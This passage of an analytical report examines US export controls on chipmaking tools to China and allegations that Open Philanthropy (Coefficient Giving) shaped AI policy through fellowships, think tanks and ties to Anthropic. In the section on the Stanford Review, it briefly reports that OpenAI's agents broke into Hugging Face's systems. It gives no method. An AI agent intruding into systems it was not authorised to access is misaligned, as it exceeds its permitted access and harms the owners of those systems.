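CTS's worst case is much closer. If China keeps importing at the 2024–25 rate, Brown thinks it could come near to parity, or even reach it, within about ten years. A rough calculation suggests that imports alone would not get it there. Ninety machines a year for nine years would bring the total to

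343 + 9 × 90 = 1,153 machines,

or about 3.4 times as many as now. If all machines were equally productive, the most China could make would rise from a tenth of American output to about a third. The rest of the gap has to close for other reasons, and Brown's scenario does include slower growth in American production and a concerted Chinese effort on AI.

| Tool imports | China's use of its machines | American output relative to China's |
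|---|---|---|
| Stop now | A tenth for AI chips | 100 times |
| Stop now | All for AI chips | 10 times |
| 90 a year for nine years | A tenth for AI chips | about 30 times |
| 90 a year for nine years | All for AI chips | about 3 times |

The last two rows come from the rough calculation, not CTS's forecast. They suggest that an export ban is worth a factor of about three, so it would be misleading to compare the hundredfold gap with parity and credit the ban with the whole difference. A factor of three is still a lot of compute, and few other policies could plausibly do as much.

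The projection also depends on rapid American growth. Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i in a well-equipped factory could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalent Huawei chips a year. If all 270 did, China could make 27 million a year, with about as much processing power as 21 million H100s, or roughly the world's stock of AI compute in May 2026. For that to be only a tenth of American output, American companies would have to get more than 200 million H100 equivalents a year by the mid-2030s. This is possible if the boom continues, but a slump in AI spending would shrink the gap without any change in China.

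### Can China make its own machines?

CTS assumes that China won't make enough good DUV machines of its own to expand AI chip production significantly before the 2030s. It also assumes that China will learn to make the other tools that American rules restrict, such as tools for etching and depositing thin layers of material. The second assumption favors China, so it makes the estimate of the American lead more cautious.

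In an earlier brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, CSET judged that China would "very likely" fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. That forecast has held up reasonably well so far, but Chinese immersion machines have now reached early production. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped worldwide in 2025. The Chinese machines are also slower and less reliable, and they depend on foreign components, mostly Japanese.

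Twenty machines would replace less than a quarter of what CTS estimates China imported in 2025. If production quadrupled again in 2028, it would reach 80 machines, close to the recent import rate. Two planned figures are a very poor basis for a trend, and the number of machines doesn't measure how well they work. But the assumption about China's production is the most important one to track, because a ban loses most of its value once China can supply itself.

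### Objections to the report and the ban

Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* calls the total of 343 plausible but questions some of the report's other estimates. ASML's accounts aren't detailed enough to reconstruct CTS's import figures, but they do provide a rough check. If CTS's figures are right, China bought about 70 percent of the 129 immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 and 68 percent of the 131 it sold in 2025. No one outside China knows how many of the machines are running, and CTS's total doesn't subtract those that factories have retired or re-exported.

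Imports may also have peaked. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though ASML has said some of the 2024 deliveries were a backlog of delayed orders. If sales stay low, the figure of 90 machines a year is too high. But these shares measure revenue from all of ASML's systems, and CTS estimates that China still took 60 to 70 percent of immersion machines through early 2026.

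Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* attacks the ban more broadly, on three main grounds. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which are used in cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without new machines. Toolmakers would lose revenue that helps pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Chinese factories would also switch to domestic suppliers faster.

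The first point is the hardest for CTS to answer. The same machine can make a chip for a car or part of an AI accelerator, so a ban that closes the loophole must also restrict harmless production. The third point is weaker. Local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, even though China was buying ASML machines at a record pace for much of that time. Continued sales did not prevent the switch to local suppliers, though other American controls may have encouraged it.

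According to the same article, about 40 percent of the chips made with China's method are usable, half the usual rate. This low yield suggests that the machines are less of a threat than their number implies, but also that China would need many more of them to catch up, which makes withholding them more effective.

The Dutch government and the European Commission want Congress to drop the bill. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," the Dutch trade minister said, referring to ASML's home town. China might retaliate, as it has by restricting rare earths. Brown and ChinaTalk discussed the possibility that a gradual restriction would be less likely to provoke retaliation.

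### Losses and gains in Congress

Supporters of chip controls lost the fight over the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it, according to Eastland. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills in the final defense package.

A scandal was a major reason for the change. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an extramarital affair, then returned 11 days later. American intelligence reportedly identified the woman as a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies, according to The Korea Times. Sponsors from both parties cited the affair and Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed in demanding that the package include the bills. Democrats had also just won control of the next Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the measures.

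No think tank can take credit for any of that. But members had written all three bills months earlier, so the scandal explains why the bills advanced much better than it explains what they contain. The groups had their best chance to influence the bills during the drafting, when lawmakers needed evidence and workable details. CTS's report came out after most of the drafting, but it seems to have supplied numbers for the debate. The Hindustan Times article, which opposes the policy CTS recommends, cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese factories, very close to CTS's count.

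The toolmakers won a concession. The House version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies from servicing immersion machines anywhere in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement to get American permission for restricted tools. CTS had asked for servicing restrictions only at advanced factories, so the weaker text may still give it much of what it wanted, depending on how often officials grant permission.

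### New money since 2025

It is unclear who funds CTS. ChinaTalk describes it both as affiliated with IFP and as spun out of it, and neither description shows who funded the lithography report. Khan spent years at CSET, which received earlier grants from Open Philanthropy, but that isn't evidence that Coefficient Giving funds his new organization.

CTS would have fit poorly with Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026 and discouraged applications to start organizations with several broad objectives. Khan wants CTS to study chipmaking, robotics and why America leads in AI models, anticipating what policymakers will need in one to three years. Coefficient Giving could still have funded such a group outside the call.

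Coefficient Giving expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026 and said it was excited about the applications it had funded. Its closing notice doesn't name them, so readers can't tell from it how many were about compute. Successful applicants could also get money from more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about such grants, so some projects its staff recommended may not appear among its own grants.

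The Hewlett Foundation, which had given CSET small grants, has become a much larger donor in the wider field. In February 2026 it announced $10 million in exploratory grants for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The recipients it listed that April included RAND, Georgetown University and the Institute for Security and Technology, along with groups with quite different politics, such as the AI Now Institute and Stanford's Hoover Institution (Hewlett Foundation (2026)). Hoover received $2.5 million, according to PR Newswire's *The Hoover Institution's Technology Policy Accelerator Awarded $2.5 Million Grant*. That left $7.5 million for at least twelve others, an average of at most $625,000 each.

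In July the foundation followed this with a five-year, $100 million initiative (Hewlett Foundation (2026)). That is $20 million a year, not far below the roughly $28 million a year Open Philanthropy committed to the seven compute and security groups between January 2019 and June 2025. But the initiative covers three technologies, and its priorities are protecting infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, reducing the security risks of new technology, and helping governments write rules for it. Chip controls could fit under the last priority, but the announcement doesn't mention them.

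## What have Congress and the press alleged about the funder's influence?

Critics have accused Open Philanthropy of placing friendly staff in government, of backing a think tank that nearly won public money without competing for it, and of promoting rules that would help Anthropic, in which its main donor had invested. Many of the facts they cite are right. Open Philanthropy did pay for fellows in offices that worked on AI policy, and several people close to it had ties to Anthropic. But the critics have not produced evidence that the donor instructed any fellow or official, and many of their complaints have little to do with chips or AI security.

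### Fellows in government offices

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to the article, the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022, and Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

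Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping then-Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" as part of a fellow's work, so fellows almost certainly had a chance to affect policy. The dispute is over who directed them. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. These answers are weak evidence about who directed the fellows, because a senator's office is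 unlikely to admit that an outsider wrote its bill.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that the program did not pursue particular policies, send fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organization. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but that applicants did not have to hold any particular worldview.

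These statements are compatible, but the document weakens Horizon's defense a little. A person can be interested in catastrophic risks and still think them unlikely, but someone who thinks the whole subject is science fiction probably won't apply. A donor can therefore affect who enters government without rejecting anyone for their opinions.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. Applied strictly, that rule would end most specialist fellowships, since donors usually pay for experts in subjects they care about. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from, which would be much easier to adopt.

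The charge of secrecy grew as other outlets repeated it. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in her Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is too strong, because Horizon published a list of its fellows' names and placements, which Politico used. Still, a citizen who meets a senator's aide would not know to check it.

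### Fellows who worked on chips

Politico's article was mostly about licensing and extinction risk. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* showed the link to export controls more clearly. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophes.) Horizon's profile of one fellow described her work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another fellow worked at BIS, where he studied whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to continue working in government.

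Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, also hosted a fellow. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Neither Khan's 2021 plan nor Muehlhauser's 2023 list includes the bill's main idea, priority for American buyers, so if the fellow helped, it was probably not by copying a proposal from the funder's circle.

Rounds also had a Horizon AI fellow in 2023, and in April 2025 he introduced the bill to reward people who report export violations. But the fellow may well have left by then, because the bill came eighteen months after Politico's article and fellowships seem to have lasted a year unless both sides extended them.

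Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Examiner, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken some too. That makes the program hard to call partisan. But the split isn't evidence that the program was neutral on chips, because export controls have strong support in both parties. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI and against heavy regulation, which is better evidence of neutrality because a program that demanded loyalty would not select many fellows like that.

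Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023 alone, more than 26 times the three grants earmarked for compute. Most of this money had nothing to do with chips, because Horizon's fellows also cover biosecurity and other subjects. But a single fellow at BIS may influence chip policy more than several reports that BIS staff don't have time to read.

### Cruz's inquiry into outside pay

Senator Ted Cruz pursued Politico's allegation in July 2024, when he wrote to the Commerce Department and three other agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to the government while continuing to pay them. President Biden's executive order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House reported that they had met all the early deadlines but hired only 150 people for AI work. In his letter to Commerce, published by the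 Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asked who had done the rest of the work and suggested that outside groups had supplied the staff.

This is a poor inference, because agencies could have given the work to existing employees, a possibility Cruz himself listed. He relied on a *New York Post* report for the claim that Moskovitz was paying staff at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. He then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. Moskovitz's company, Asana, makes software for managing office work, so the conclusion depends on treating his charity as an arm of the AI companies he had backed.

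Cruz's complaint about transparency was better supported. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so neither Congress nor the public can easily count them. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) pointed out that he was not the first official to complain about the law's secrecy. He asked for names, duties and copies of the agreements, which would have allowed a proper test of his theory.

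Cruz's committee had meanwhile hired a Horizon fellow full-time, though Cruz may have had no say in that, since Democrats controlled the committee. An aide told Politico that the fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

### Ben Buchanan's White House job

In April 2026, a records request produced more specific evidence about Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, used the same personnel law to bring Buchanan from CSET to the White House. Semafor has called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions.

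If that description is right, CSET had another former colleague close to the decision besides Khan. But the headline goes further than the documents, which show who hired Buchanan and how he was paid, not that CSET shaped the policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers ultimately paid for his work, not the donor. A Horizon fellow's salary, by contrast, comes from philanthropy.

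The policy also fits badly with the idea that Buchanan was carrying out CSET's plan, which had favored chip sales to Chinese civilian buyers.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often choose people who already agree with them. That would explain why evidence of donors giving orders is so rare.

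The Examiner gave the story a commercial angle by noting that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021 and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in 2025. This is a weak explanation for the original controls because when they were issued in October 2022, Anthropic was less than two years old and had not released its first Claude model. The article also misleadingly says that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", although most of the 2022 controls were still in force in April 2026.

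Matheny himself provided better evidence of influence on export controls. At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, the month the Commerce Department revised its chip rules, he said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". As RAND's president speaking to his own staff, he had reason to make their work sound important, and "informed" could mean anything from giving a briefing to writing a draft. But he was in a position to know, and most of the critics' material lacks such a direct claim about chips.

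### The award that NIST planned for RAND

On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that Biden's order had directed to set up an AI Safety Institute. NIST had told their staff that it planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. The letter did not name the groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified RAND as one of them, citing two anonymous sources, but Lucas's spokeswoman would not confirm this.

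The members complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process. They also complained that AI safety research was often secretive and short of evidence, and said NIST should hold its grantees to normal scientific standards. A footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review.

RAND denied this and said the report had gone through its usual quality checks, including peer review, according to technoartistsnews' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a copy of Politico's updated story. The two sides may have meant different things by peer review. A journal editor picks reviewers whom the author does not control, while a think tank generally arranges its own review. For RAND's study of model weights, one of the two reviewers came from CNAS, which had the same donor as RAND. That doesn't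 make the review worthless, but a science committee could understandably want a more independent one.

NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". AIPressRoom reported that five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models. This request may not have been a response to the committee.

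It is unclear whether RAND ever received an award. In written answers to the same committee after a hearing in May 2024, NIST (2024) said Congress had cut its research account by $33 million. NIST planned to take $12.3 million of that from grants and similar awards, mostly ones it had not yet made. Those cuts could have eliminated any money meant for RAND. Lucas and Lofgren did not ask about RAND in any of their thirteen written questions, so they may have considered the matter closed by then.

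The members were right to object to the process. RAND had helped draft the order that gave NIST this work, and would then have received money to do some of it without competing. But their objection concerns NIST and RAND much more than Open Philanthropy, whose connection was that it had given RAND over $15 million that year. The NIST award was for AI safety research, and no one reported that it had anything to do with chips.

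### Ties to Anthropic

The links between the funder's circle and Anthropic are well documented.

| Person | Role at the funder or a grantee | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main donor, with Cari Tuna | Joined a $124 million investment round in 2021 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Led grantmaking on AI governance | One of four board members in October 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Founder and former chief executive | Married its president, Daniela Amodei, in 2017; took a job there in January 2025 |
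| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND; first director of CSET | Joined the trust that oversees the company in September 2023 |

Karnofsky had also shared a home with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The funder gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. A year before the grant, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity.

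A rough calculation also counts against the profit motive. The funder's awards to the seven compute and security groups came to about $179 million. To earn that back from a stake worth $500 million, the grants would have had to increase its value by

$179 million / $500 million ≈ 36 percent.

The stake was presumably worth much less when most of the grants were made, so the increase would have had to be even larger. The first $55 million went to CSET in January 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so the grants would have made little sense as an investment strategy.

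Personal ties can also bias people, which Levine's answer does not address. People whose friends or spouses run a company may sincerely believe that it is the responsible one, and may judge policies partly by how they would affect it. Selling the stake would also have dealt with the financial conflict better than moving it to a charity. Moskovitz can no longer profit personally, but as long as the charity holds the stake, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

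It matters more whether the policies favored Anthropic, and the answer varies by policy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing rules, so the rules would entrench existing monopolies. Levine replied that the burden would fall on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because small ones would not be building models dangerous enough to need a license.

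Each is right about a different kind of small company. Suppose a license costs $5 million. A start-up whose models are far below the threshold pays nothing and gains a slight advantage. A company trying to reach the frontier with its first $70 million training run pays an extra 7 percent, while an established developer spending $1 billion on a run pays an extra 0.5 percent. Licensing would therefore protect the leaders mainly from their most serious challengers. It isn't clear that Anthropic wanted this protection. Jack Clark, one of its founders, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". In any case, Biden's order only required companies to report.

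A donor who wanted to enrich Anthropic could have chosen better policies to support. Chip controls help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, but they help OpenAI and Google in the same way. Standards for protecting model weights cost Anthropic money. Export controls on models, which Muehlhauser suggested in 2023, would limit its sales, as the order on Fable and Mythos did in June 2026.

### Attacks from industry and the White House

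Opponents of chip controls, such as Nvidia, have interests at least as direct. David Sacks endorsed the objection that the AI OVERWATCH Act weakened the president's authority. That objection would apply equally if no foundation had ever funded a chip study. Having an interest does not make Nvidia wrong to oppose the controls or Anthropic wrong to support them. But a reader who discounts CNAS's research because of its donor should discount Nvidia's claims more, since Nvidia earns money directly from the policy it wants.

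Cruz has a different interest, the technology industry in his home state of Texas, which he warned European-style regulation would hurt. In late 2024 he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI, the British grantee, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) cites as evidence that GovAI was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute, had sent comments to federal agencies, and had met policymakers in Washington. It also cites a NIST document on preventing the misuse of advanced models, which referred to GovAI's work several times.

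Those citations are good evidence that officials used GovAI's research, but using published research is normal and does not make the researchers foreign agents. GovAI told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities. Cruz's announcement did not mention Open Philanthropy, which had by then committed more than $9 million to GovAI. Much of the money behind the alleged foreign influence therefore came from an American billionaire. Cruz's case depended instead on GovAI's British base and its directors' nationality.

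Six House Republicans made another request to the Justice Department in July 2026. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) concerns groups linked to China that oppose American data centers and export controls. It relies heavily on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin, and does not name Coefficient Giving or its grantees. The members treated opposition to export controls as a possible sign of foreign influence, but the funder's chip experts support those controls.

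The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, did name the funder in October 2026. It accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI development after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. It listed Coefficient Giving as a major donor to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in, and to other groups where the people involved had worked. The article also described their forum accounts, marriages and former relationships.

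Most of this shows only that people in a small field know each other. Even without a plan, one would expect an attack to lead to an open letter, an investigation and then calls for a slowdown. The Review's best evidence is that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic in protest, 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. He had clearly arranged the publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, but that is not evidence of what a donor wanted. The Review's article doesn't mention chips or export controls, so even if all its accusations were true, they would not be evidence about the research on compute.

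### Do present harms lose out?

Some of the funder's critics want more regulation of AI. Raji told Politico that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from problems AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress has a very short attention span for technology. If it passes only one law on AI, a law about hypothetical catastrophes could take the place of one about discrimination. RAND's spokesman replied, correctly, that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk at once, but this does not address Venkatasubramanian's concern about Congress.

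Cruz made almost the opposite complaint. He wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it had listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. That list is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Open Philanthropy's grantees used talk of catastrophe to keep social harms off the agenda.

Raji and Venkatasubramanian also have a stake, since attention to present harms would raise the standing of their own work. They had much less money, however. In September 2023, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League held a civil rights briefing at the Capitol, but Raji thought their loose alliance could not match Open Philanthropy's network. A donor who pays for so many of the available experts can make one set of worries seem like the consensus.

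The argument is strongest for licensing and other general AI laws, which compete directly with civil rights rules for space in a bill. It is much weaker for chip controls, because export bills go mainly through the foreign affairs and banking committees, and their supporters' arguments are usually about China. Dropping the GAIN AI Act, for example, would not have won a lawmaker any votes for a law against biased hiring software.
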